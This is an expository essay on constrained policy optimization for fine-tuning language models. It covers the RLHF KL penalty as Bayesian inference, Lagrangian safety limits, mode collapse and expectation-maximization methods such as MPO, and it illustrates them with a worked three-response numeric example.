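# Constrained policy optimization as probabilistic inference, and what it implies for fine-tuning language models

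## Fine-tuning a language model with a reward, a cost and a reference model

Constrained policy optimization is a branch of reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. It seeks behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping a measured cost, usually harm or risk, under a limit. Much of the theory comes from work on communication networks and robots. Developers of large language models face the same conflict between reward and cost, because the most helpful reply to a request is sometimes the most harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

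Probability theory offers another way to derive such training rules. We assume that the outcome was good, treat that as evidence, and infer which actions probably led to it, rather than search for the actions that bring the most reward. For ordinary reward training of language models, both approaches give the same formula, but adding a safety limit complicates the comparison.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes three phases in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model on human preferences. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of responses from that model, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that scores how helpful a response is, to those comparisons. In the last phase, the developers train the language model to produce responses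 that score highly. This training starts from the first-phase model, and a penalty discourages the new model from drifting far from a fixed copy of it, called the reference model.

### One prompt, three responses

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, x, and the action can be the entire response, y, so the policy is a probability distribution over responses, π(y | x). The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) uses this formulation. It was an early application of RLHF to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

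The running example has one prompt, a request for help with something that a person could misuse, and three possible responses to it, though a real model has an astronomical number of possible responses. The numbers used in the example are invented.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | −2 |
| Careful answer | 0.3 | 2 | −1 |
| Hazardous answer | 0.5 | 3 | +2 |

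The reward measures helpfulness and the cost measures harm, with unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. The limit on average cost is 0, and the KL coefficient β, the weight on staying close to the reference model, is 1. Before fine-tuning, the reference model has an average reward of 2.1 and an average cost of 0.3, slightly over the limit.

### Scores from comparisons

People are poor at putting absolute numbers on text. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that their labelers could not make fine quantitative distinctions consistently, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores. RLHF therefore asks which response is better, and recovers a score with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

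P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward. When two answers have equal rewards, labelers are equally likely to prefer either one. In the example, the hazardous answer scores 1 higher than the careful one, so labelers judging helpfulness alone would prefer it about 73% of the time. The careful answer scores 2 higher than the refusal, so they would prefer it about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means choosing the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Those choices are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four samples themselves, on sentiment and summarization tasks, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

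Only differences in reward enter the formula. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. This is harmless for a reward but a problem for a cost with a limit. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) shows that an absolute threshold has no meaning until somebody fixes the zero point. If we subtract 0.3 from every cost in the table, each comparison comes out as before, but the reference model's average cost falls from 0.3 to 0 and it now meets the limit. One could state the limit relative to the reference model's average cost, so that such shifts have no effect, but that is a different constraint. Dai and colleagues instead train a separate cost model and fix its zero point by also labeling each response safe or unsafe.

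### Distance from the reference model

A policy that maximized reward and nothing else would give the hazardous answer every time. The trouble goes beyond hazardous answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even a perfect reward would push a language model to put all its probability on the single best-scoring text (or on several, if they tie), which destroys the variety that makes it useful. The standard remedy is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

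KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

The sum runs over all responses. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them can change it greatly. Suppose a policy π never refuses. It divides the reference model π₀'s 0.2 probability of refusing between the other two responses in proportion to their original probabilities, giving 0.375 to the careful answer and 0.625 to the hazardous one. Then KL(π ‖ π₀) is only 0.22, but KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite because π₀ sometimes refuses and π never does.

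The infinite version is the forward KL, which runs from a fixed distribution to the model being trained. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as mass-covering, meaning that the trained model must give some probability to every response the fixed distribution can produce. The reverse KL, from the trained model to the fixed distribution, is mode-seeking. It lets the model drop some responses but penalizes it for producing responses that are unlikely under the fixed distribution. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL from its training data. RLHF usually penalizes the reverse KL. In one test on mathematical reasoning, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with the reverse KL, probably because the forward KL kept the model's output more varied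 than the task required.

With the penalty in place, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and the KL term too is an average over prompts. A small β lets reward move the policy further. Always giving the hazardous answer has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the reference model, so at β = 1 it scores 3 − 0.69 = 2.31, better than the 2.1 from leaving the model as it was. At β = 2 it scores 1.61, and leaving the model alone would be the better of the two. Neither is the best policy available, which turns out to be a reweighted copy of the reference model. Doubling every reward and doubling β leaves that best policy unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards; Ziegler and colleagues normalized theirs to mean 0 and variance 1.

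They said that the penalty preserves variety, keeps the policy to the kinds of text on which the reward model is reliable, and, in their style tasks, kept the writing coherent and on topic, which the labelers had not been asked to judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the reference model gives a response probability zero, any policy with a finite penalty must also give it probability zero.

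Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, cite evidence for and against the penalty and add that without it the optimal policy is degenerate. In the inference reading, the reference model is the prior and enters only through the KL term, so removing that term removes the prior.

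### A limit on cost

The general framework for reward under a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. To this ordinary decision process it adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Routledge, which publishes Altman's book on the subject, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. With one cost the problem is

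maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) and C(π) are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost, and d is the limit.

For a language model, the framework reduces to one step, in which the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. R(π) and C(π) become the averages E[r(x, y)] and E[c(x, y)]. Latham and Moharrami use this form, with the KL penalty included in the objective. They warn that an average is "not a per-prompt, per-response, or distribution-shift guarantee."

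The two fields also define costs differently. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022), the source of the constrained update discussed here, defines costs as non-negative. The cost model of Dai and colleagues gives safe responses negative scores, and the table above uses this convention.

The Lagrangian turns a problem with a limit into one without, by charging for the cost:

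L(π, λ) = R(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the number of reward units subtracted for each unit of cost, so a response's net score is r − λc. At λ = 0.5 the careful answer scores 2.5 and the hazardous answer 2, which reverses their order. The refusal has zero reward but scores 1 because its cost is negative. Stating the limit and solving for λ avoids having to guess a fixed value. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) argues that no simple relation connects a chosen weight to the resulting cost, so tuning the weight can be as hard as the original problem.

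To solve for it, let g(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies at a given λ. This can never be lower than the best value attainable within the limit, since a policy that respects the limit pays no net charge and may collect a credit. Strong duality is the case in which the lowest of these upper bounds is exact:

min over λ ≥ 0 of g(λ) = the best value of R(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) with C(π) ≤ d

When it holds, we can search over one number, λ, instead of over policies. Boyd and Vandenberghe's slides for *Convex Optimization* give a way to check the answer. The best λ is zero unless the best policy is exactly at the limit.

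Slater's condition guarantees strong duality for convex problems. It requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with room to spare:

C(π) < d for at least one policy π

In the example, always refusing has an average cost of −2 against a limit of 0, so the condition holds with a slack of 2. If the limit were −2, there would be no slack. Constant refusal would be the only permitted policy, and no finite λ would produce it, because any finite λ leaves the other two responses with some probability. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses an upper bound on the multiplier λ that has this slack in its denominator, so more slack gives a smaller bound.

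The language-model problem is convex over all possible distributions, because a mixture of two policies is itself a policy and its average cost is the same mixture of theirs. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, stress that the objective is no longer concave in the weights of a neural network. Decision processes with many steps are not convex in the policy either, but strong duality still holds for them under Slater's condition. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) credits this result to Altman for finite sets of states and actions. Paternain and colleagues proved it for continuous ones, and found that the loss from using a network can be made small if the network can approximate any policy closely. This suggests that a large network could represent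 a nearly optimal policy, but it doesn't show that gradient training will find one.

### Bayes' rule and expectation-maximization

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It multiplies the prior, the probability before the evidence, by the likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, and then rescales so that the results add up to one:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

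Suppose the reference model refuses with probability 0.2, answers carefully with probability 0.3 and gives a hazardous answer with probability 0.5. We then learn only that its response to a prompt is longer than a hundred words, which is true of 10% of refusals, 80% of careful answers and 40% of hazardous ones. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.02, 0.24 and 0.20. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.04 for a refusal, 0.52 for a careful answer and 0.43 for a hazardous one. Korbak and colleagues interpret reward training in the same way, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward, scaled by β, in place of the likelihood.

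Expectation-maximization is a method for fitting a model when some of the relevant data is hidden. For example, we might want to estimate the average heights of men and women from a list of adults' heights that doesn't record sex. We need the averages to guess each person's sex, but we can't calculate them without knowing who is in each group. The method therefore starts with rough averages and repeats two steps. The E-step (expectation) uses the current averages to compute the probability that each person belongs to each group. The M-step (maximization) recomputes the averages using those probabilities as weights. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, though the process can stop short of the best fit. In the version of Liu and colleagues, the evidence is success at the task, and the hidden data is the actions behind it. Their E-step computes a better distribution over actions,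 subject to the cost limit, and their M-step trains the policy network to imitate it.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, with costs supplied by the environment. A language model has a vast space of possible responses, and its rewards and costs are estimates fitted to human judgments. Does the constrained update still work under these conditions? If it does, what does describing the procedure as inference obscure about the reward given up for safety and the harm that a limit on average cost still allows?

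## Reward maximization with a KL penalty as a Bayesian posterior

For ordinary reward training, with no limit on cost, the inference reading is exact and the proof takes a few lines. Bayes' rule needs evidence, and a reward isn't an observation, so the derivation begins by inventing one. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses an optimality variable O, which equals 1 when an action is optimal and 0 when it is not. The tutorial brings together several earlier versions of this idea under the name control as inference. Its central assumption is that the probability of optimality grows exponentially with reward:

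P(O = 1 | x, y) = exp(r(x, y) / β)

Levine defines one such variable for every step of a task. We treat a complete response as a single step, so we need only one. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no reward may exceed zero. We can ensure this by subtracting the highest reward from every reward. In the running example, the rewards 0, 2 and 3 become −3, −1 and 0. At β = 1, the probability of optimality is 0.05 for the refusal, 0.37 for the careful answer and 1 for the hazardous answer.

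We can picture this as a filter on the reference model's responses. The filter keeps each response with the probability just calculated, which is 5% for refusals, 37% for careful answers and 100% for hazardous answers. O = 1 means that the filter kept the response, which happens 62% of the time. Of the kept responses, 1.6% are refusals, 17.8% are careful answers and 80.6% are hazardous answers. Bayes' rule gives the same three numbers, with the reference model as the prior and the filter's rates as the likelihood.

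### The evidence lower bound

With three responses we can add up the probability of O = 1 directly. A real language model has far too many possible responses for that. Variational inference replaces the sum with an optimization: take a policy π that we can sample from, and adjust it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The derivation multiplies and divides by π inside the sum:

log P(O = 1 | x) = log Σ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

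= log Σ π(y | x) × [π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / π(y | x)]

≥ Σ π(y | x) × log [π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / π(y | x)]

= E[r(x, y)] / β − KL(π ‖ π₀)

The inequality is Jensen's, which holds here because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The last line is called the evidence lower bound because it can't exceed the log probability of the evidence. Multiplying it by β gives the RLHF objective. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, which turns the KL term into a bonus for random behaviour. Korbak and colleagues use the reference model as the prior instead.

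We can also say exactly how far the bound falls short. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses to a prompt, and let π* be the posterior:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Then π₀ exp(r / β) equals Z π*, and substituting this into the bound gives, for each prompt,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

β log Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective rises only when the policy's divergence from the posterior falls, and the best policy is the posterior itself. In their main text, Korbak and colleagues write the objective as proportional to the negative of this divergence, which leaves out β log Z. That constant is the highest score any policy can reach, so it is worth keeping.

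The identity holds for rewards of any sign, so we can use the original rewards. The three weights are 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.2, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.5 × e³ = 10.04. They sum to Z = 12.46, so log Z = 2.52.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference model | Objective | KL from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.10 | 0 | 2.10 | 0.42 |
| Always hazardous | 3.00 | 0.69 | 2.31 | 0.22 |
| Posterior | 2.77 | 0.25 | 2.52 | 0 |

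In each row, the last two columns add up to 2.52, apart from rounding. The posterior's average cost is 1.40, compared with 0.3 for the reference model and a limit of 0. The formula does not limit the cost, and in this example the most helpful response is also the most harmful.

### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues write that fine-tuning a language model to fit preferences "is essentially a Bayesian inference problem", which is a stronger conclusion than the algebra alone supports. Their argument assumes that the reference model is a prior, that the exponentiated reward is a likelihood, and that training approximates the posterior. The identity holds without these assumptions, but they determine how much else we can borrow from Bayesian statistics, such as its rules for weighing evidence.

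A prior normally expresses a belief about which hypothesis is true, but the reference model's 0.5 for the hazardous answer is how often it writes that answer. That frequency is exactly the right prior if we ask which response the model probably wrote, given that the filter kept it, but a much less natural one if we ask which response is best.

Levine points out that any uneven prior can be moved into the reward, so the mathematics doesn't determine what counts as prior and what counts as evidence either. If we give all three responses equal prior probability and add the logarithm of each one's reference probability to its reward, the rewards become −1.61, 0.80 and 2.31, and the posterior stays the same. The reason for treating the reference model as a prior therefore has to come from outside the formula. One reason is that human writing already reflects much of what people want, while a reward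 model fitted to a limited number of comparisons makes mistakes, so it seems wise to use the reward to correct the reference model rather than replace it. Someone who trusts the reward more, or can write a better one, has less reason to stay close to the reference model.

Staying close to the reference model can do harm when that model is overconfident. At β = 1, a fourth response with a reference probability of one in a million would need a reward of about 16 to become as probable as the hazardous answer, whose reward is 3. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an extreme version in control tasks with continuous actions. The experiment fixed the reference policy's average action at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance, then shrank the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients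 exploded, training became unstable and returns fell, even though the average action had not changed.

### Exponentiated reward as a likelihood

A likelihood needs an observation, but nobody observes O in reward training. The derivation instead assumes that O = 1 and infers the distribution over texts given that assumption. Korbak and colleagues give one case in which the likelihood is literal. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the exponentiated reward is that probability, and P(O = 1) is the chance that a random sample from the model is inoffensive.

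Rewards fitted to comparisons have no such meaning, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Subtracting 3 from every reward in the example made P(O = 1) equal to 62%. Subtracting 4 instead would make it 23% and leave the posterior unchanged. In statistics, the probability of the evidence helps to choose between models, but here it depends on the arbitrary constant subtracted from the rewards.

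Reward training moves the reference model further than a single real observation would. Suppose the model writes a response and a labeler prefers it to the careful answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of this preference is 12% if the response is a refusal, 50% if it is another careful answer and 73% if it is a hazardous answer. Updating on that judgment gives these responses probabilities of 4.4%, 27.8% and 67.8%, while reward training gives the hazardous answer 80.6%. The two updates would agree only if the careful answer in the comparison were replaced by a response so good that it almost always won, since the chance of beating it is then nearly proportional to exp(r).

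In reward training, the developer also chooses the strength of the update by setting β. In ordinary inference the strength comes from the data, and ten observations count for more than one. Halving β squares the likelihood, which has the same effect as counting the evidence twice. In the example, as β falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, the hazardous answer's probability rises from 68.8% to 80.6% to 92.4%, and the average cost rises from 1.00 to 1.40 to 1.77. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian perspective currently gives little guidance on choosing such settings. This seems to me the weakest of the three premises.

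### Training as approximate inference

The identity supports the remaining premise, that training approximates the posterior, only if the policy can represent any distribution. A real network may be unable to represent the posterior, and training may stop before reaching it. Korbak and colleagues use this gap to separate modelling from inference, which they consider the main benefit of their view. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, and inference means getting a system to sample from it. The target is usually defined by exponentiating the reward, but a yes-or-no rule, such as a ban on curse words, would instead give a target that excludes every offending response.

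The separation lets developers tell failures of modelling from failures of training. If the trained model in the running example gave hazardous answers 80.6% of the time, better training would not help, because that rate is what the target specifies, and the fault would lie in the modelling. Training and filtering can also be seen as two ways to reach the same target. Fine-tuning fits a network to it, while a filter draws responses from the reference model and discards those that fail. In principle, a developer could use a filter to check whether a target is worth having before training a model on it. The filter in the example keeps 62% of responses, but with a real model, where the best possible response may score far above the typical one, it could discard nearly everything.

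Korbak and colleagues also mention a pattern that their account doesn't explain. In RLHF experiments at Anthropic in 2022, average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. A short calculation partly explains this. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the posterior's average reward is higher by σ²/β and its KL divergence from the reference model is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). Training would follow the same line if it passed close to the posteriors for smaller and smaller β, but the calculation doesn't show that it does.

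Their last argument is that RLHF works because it matches a distribution, rather than because it maximizes reward. As evidence, they cite generative distributional control, which works well without reinforcement learning by minimizing the forward KL from a target distribution to the model. They also cite the collapse that occurs when reward is maximized without a KL penalty, but that evidence looks weaker now that some developers train without one.

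### Whether the posterior preserves variety

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states a similar claim as a corollary. If the reference model gives every action some probability, so does the best policy under the penalty, so it can't collapse onto one or a few actions.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same posterior and reach the opposite verdict. Mode collapse is the loss of all but one kind of good response. They divide the posterior probability of one response by that of another, which cancels Z:

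π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting. If two responses have equal rewards, such as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, their probability ratio stays the same as in the reference model for any value of β, so an unusual solution remains unusual. According to the ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, this happens regardless of the training algorithm.

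Much of the dispute is about definitions. At β = 0.1, the posterior in the running example gives the careful answer a probability of about 1 in 37,000. This satisfies the corollary because it is above zero, but hardly any user would see a careful answer. GX-Chen and colleagues instead require every high-reward response to have a high probability. Korbak and colleagues were comparing the penalty with no penalty, which would remove the careful answer entirely. Their claim holds in that comparison, but in any other it depends heavily on β. Even at β = 1, the example loses variety. The effective number of equally probable responses, measured by the exponential of the entropy, falls from 2.8 to 1.7.

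GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and any other output earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With equal rewards, however, the posterior keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that produces only 1s has overshot this target unless the ratio was already extreme, and a run that produces only 2s has missed it. Some of the collapse therefore looks like a failure to reach the posterior, which is a problem of inference rather than modelling.

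Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, changes the target distribution by adjusting rewards. It sets a reward threshold for good responses and picks the good response with the highest reference probability as the anchor. It then adjusts the rewards of the other good responses so that all good responses, including the anchor, have the same posterior probability. With a threshold of 2 in the running example, the hazardous answer is the anchor, the careful answer's reward rises from 2 to 3.51, and each has a posterior probability of 49.5%. In the number task, many runs with this change produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

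The results on realistic tasks are more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat data and counted distinct kinds of answer to creative prompts. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after ordinary training with two standard algorithms. These differences are well within the margin of error of about 0.25, so by this count ordinary training did little measurable damage to variety, even though collapse in the number task was almost total. Their method reached 4.14 with the reverse KL and 4.62 with the forward KL. A measure of variety in meaning fell under ordinary training, and their method did not restore it. In a search for drug molecules, their method found between 4% and 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the baseline.

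Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the mode-seeking reverse KL instead. They add a training term that pulls the policy towards a reward-weighted distribution over each group of sampled answers. On hard optimization problems posed in text, their model reached a solution quality of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for the standard algorithm. But in their derivation the temperature goes to zero, so the target shrinks to the highest-scoring answer, and matching it would destroy variety under either direction of the KL. Their method also restores a positive temperature and minimizes squared error in place of the forward KL, so the improvement doesn't establish that the direction was to blame. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the reverse KL drops modes mainly when a model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A flexible model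 can match the target under either divergence.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. This is consistent with the formula for the posterior. The penalty preserves the reference model's variety among equally good responses, but when β is small, even slight differences in reward concentrate almost all the probability on the highest-reward responses.

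### When luck affects the reward

So far the reward has depended on the response alone. Suppose instead that an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays +4 or −4 at even odds. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so the sure reward is better. Conditioning on optimality scores an action by the logarithm of its average exponentiated reward. At temperature 1 the gamble gets

log(½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴) = 3.31

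and the sure reward gets 1. If both choices were equally probable beforehand, the posterior would take the gamble 91% of the time.

The mistake comes from conditioning the coin, as well as the choice, on things having gone well. Under that condition, the coin landed the right way with a probability of 99.97%, and the calculation uses this probability as if the agent could count on it. Large losses barely change the score. If the losing side gave a reward of −100, the gamble's average would fall to −48, but its score would still be 3.31. Levine attributes the problem to an assumption that the agent has some control over its environment, and warns that the resulting policies can have disastrous outcomes.

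Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy vary. The environment terms then cancel out of the evidence lower bound, and the gamble's score becomes its true average of 0. The agent now takes the gamble 27% of the time, as expected at a temperature of 1. This is still variational inference, but over a restricted set of distributions that excludes the exact posterior. When chance affects the outcome, this deliberate restriction produces a sensible policy, whereas exact inference produces the wrong one.

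The problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single response. The model chooses every token, each token is added to the text before it, and the reward model gives the finished text a fixed score. All the randomness comes from the policy, so conditioning on reward doesn't change the odds of any chance event in the environment. The prompt is outside the model's control, but training computes a separate posterior for each prompt, so conditioning doesn't make easier prompts more likely.

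When a model acts over several turns, the outcome again depends partly on chance. A user may react well or badly to the same advice, and the same command may repair a database on one occasion and corrupt it on another. Suppose a developer samples whole transcripts, keeps each one with a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, and trains the model to imitate those that remain. This keeps the transcripts in which a risky action happened to succeed and discards most of those in which it failed, so the model learns to take such risks. Training avoids this problem if it averages the reward over all outcomes and applies the KL penalty only to the model's own tokens.

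### When the agent doesn't know the environment

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that control as inference leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its environment, which is different from randomness in outcomes. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to consider what it would learn from an action as well as the reward it would receive.

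Their example has N actions. One gives a reward of 1. Another always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent doesn't know which. The rest give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent tries the unknown action once and then knows which action is best, losing at most 3 in reward compared with an agent that knew from the start. Control as inference uses the unknown action's average reward, 0, and so makes it less probable than any of the others. With 100 actions at temperature 1, the agent tries it about 0.4% of the time, and 98.6% of the time it chooses actions that cannot be the best. A true posterior over which action is best would give 50% probability to the unknown action, 50% to the one with a reward of 1, and nothing to the rest.

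O'Donoghue and colleagues measured regret, the total reward lost through not knowing the environment. With even odds on the unknown action, the best possible strategy has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one, has an average regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from control as inference, grows in proportion to the number of actions even at its best temperature. They accept that such algorithms work very well where exploration isn't the bottleneck, but they object that the "posterior" generally bears no relation to what the agent should believe from its data.

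K-learning, the repair they propose, exponentiates rewards before averaging over the agent's beliefs, rather than after. The unknown action then scores log(½e² + ½e⁻²) = 1.33, more than the sure reward of 1, so the agent soon tries it. Its regret in the example is at most 2.2. The same formula overvalued the gamble, but O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, derives it by making the agent risk-seeking only about what it doesn't know. Trying an unknown action removes that uncertainty, so the bonus shrinks as the agent learns, whereas a coin stays just as unpredictable however often it is tossed. O'Donoghue adds that a modified K-learning can handle constraints, which Thompson sampling cannot.

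Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, reconsider what "optimal" should mean over many steps. Their example is a chain of L states with a final reward of +1 or −1 at even odds. Each step along the chain carries a small penalty, and the agent can leave at any point without further penalty. The only sensible plans are to leave at once or to go all the way. An agent that decides afresh at each state, with a 50% chance of going on, needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead compute the probability that an action is optimal given that every earlier action was. Because the first step is optimal only if going all the way is, an agent that takes it keeps going, and it reaches the end in two attempts on average. Computing these probabilities exactly is usually intractable, so their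 method, VAPOR, approximates them by solving a convex optimization problem.

For a single response scored by a fixed reward model, this objection has less force, because the developer can look up the score of any response. The uncertainty is about whether the reward model is accurate. Two responses may both score 3 when one is similar to thousands that labelers compared and the other is unlike anything they saw, and the posterior treats the two alike. K-learning would favour the unfamiliar response, which is useful if labelers are going to judge it and the reward model will learn from the result. Favouring unfamiliar responses is a poor rule for a model already in use, and a worse one when a cost is uncertain, because the same optimism would mean assuming that an unfamiliar response is safe.

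## Policy updates by expectation-maximization, without and with a safety constraint

In reward training with a KL penalty, the reference model is the prior and stays fixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this kind of problem, known as KL control, as an E-step with no M-step. Expectation-maximization adds the M-step, in which a network learns to imitate the improved distribution and then becomes the prior for the next round. A robot needs these repeated rounds more than a language model that writes a single response, because the value of a robot's action depends on what the policy does afterwards, which changes as the policy is updated.

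### Maximum a posteriori policy optimization

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) builds on this idea with MPO, a practical algorithm for robot control. MPO starts from the evidence lower bound, with the current policy π as the prior and a separate distribution q over actions. The E-step raises the bound by changing q, and the M-step by changing π.

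Since an action has later consequences, MPO scores it by its value rather than its immediate reward. The value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the current policy from then on. A second network estimates these values from stored experience, including experience that earlier policies collected. Methods that can reuse old data in this way are called off-policy. The E-step then solves

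maximize E[Q(s, a)] under q, subject to KL(q ‖ π) ≤ κ

where the KL divergence is an average over states. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a hard limit κ instead of a penalty because rewards and divergences have no common scale, which makes a penalty weight hard to choose. The solution has the same form as the posterior for a language model:

q(a | s) = π(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / η) / Z(s)

The temperature η does the work of β, but nobody has to set it. It is the value that minimizes the dual function

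g(η) = ηκ + η E[log Σ π(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / η)]

This function is convex, so a simple search finds its minimum. Its slope is κ − KL(q ‖ π), so at the minimum the KL divergence of the target distribution q from the current policy π is exactly κ.

We can apply this to the running example by treating each response as an action and its reward as the action's value. With κ = 0.1, the temperature is 2.03. The probability of a hazardous answer rises from 50% to 68.6%, the average reward from 2.10 to 2.56, and the average cost from 0.30 to 1.00.

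The E-step involves no training of the policy network. MPO samples several actions in each state and calculates a weight for each. In the M-step, the network learns to make the heavily weighted actions more probable:

maximize E[log π_new(a | s)] under q, subject to KL(π ‖ π_new) ≤ ε

This is ordinary supervised learning on weighted examples, with a trust region that limits how far one update may move the policy. The limit comes from a Gaussian prior over the network's weights, centred on their current values, which explains the "a posteriori" in the name. It is meant to stop the network from overfitting the few actions sampled.

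MPO's two trust regions limit how much the policy changes in a single round, but neither ties it to its starting point. Suppose the temperature stayed at 2 and the network matched every target perfectly. Each round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/2) again, and after ten rounds the policy would give hazardous answers 99.6% of the time. Under a penalty with β = 2 and a fixed reference model, that share would stop at 68.8%, however long training lasted.

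Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on simulated control problems, including a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom. They used the same optimization settings for every task, and MPO often needed about a tenth as much data as the best existing methods.

### The on-policy version

*V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to learn from data that the current policy or a very recent one has just produced. It estimates only V(s), the expected total reward from a state, rather than the value of every action. An action's advantage is the reward that followed it minus V(s), and the weights become exp(advantage / η), rescaled to sum to one over the batch. A single agent trained this way on all 57 Atari-57 games beat previously published multi-task scores, as did one trained on the 30 tasks of DMLab-30.

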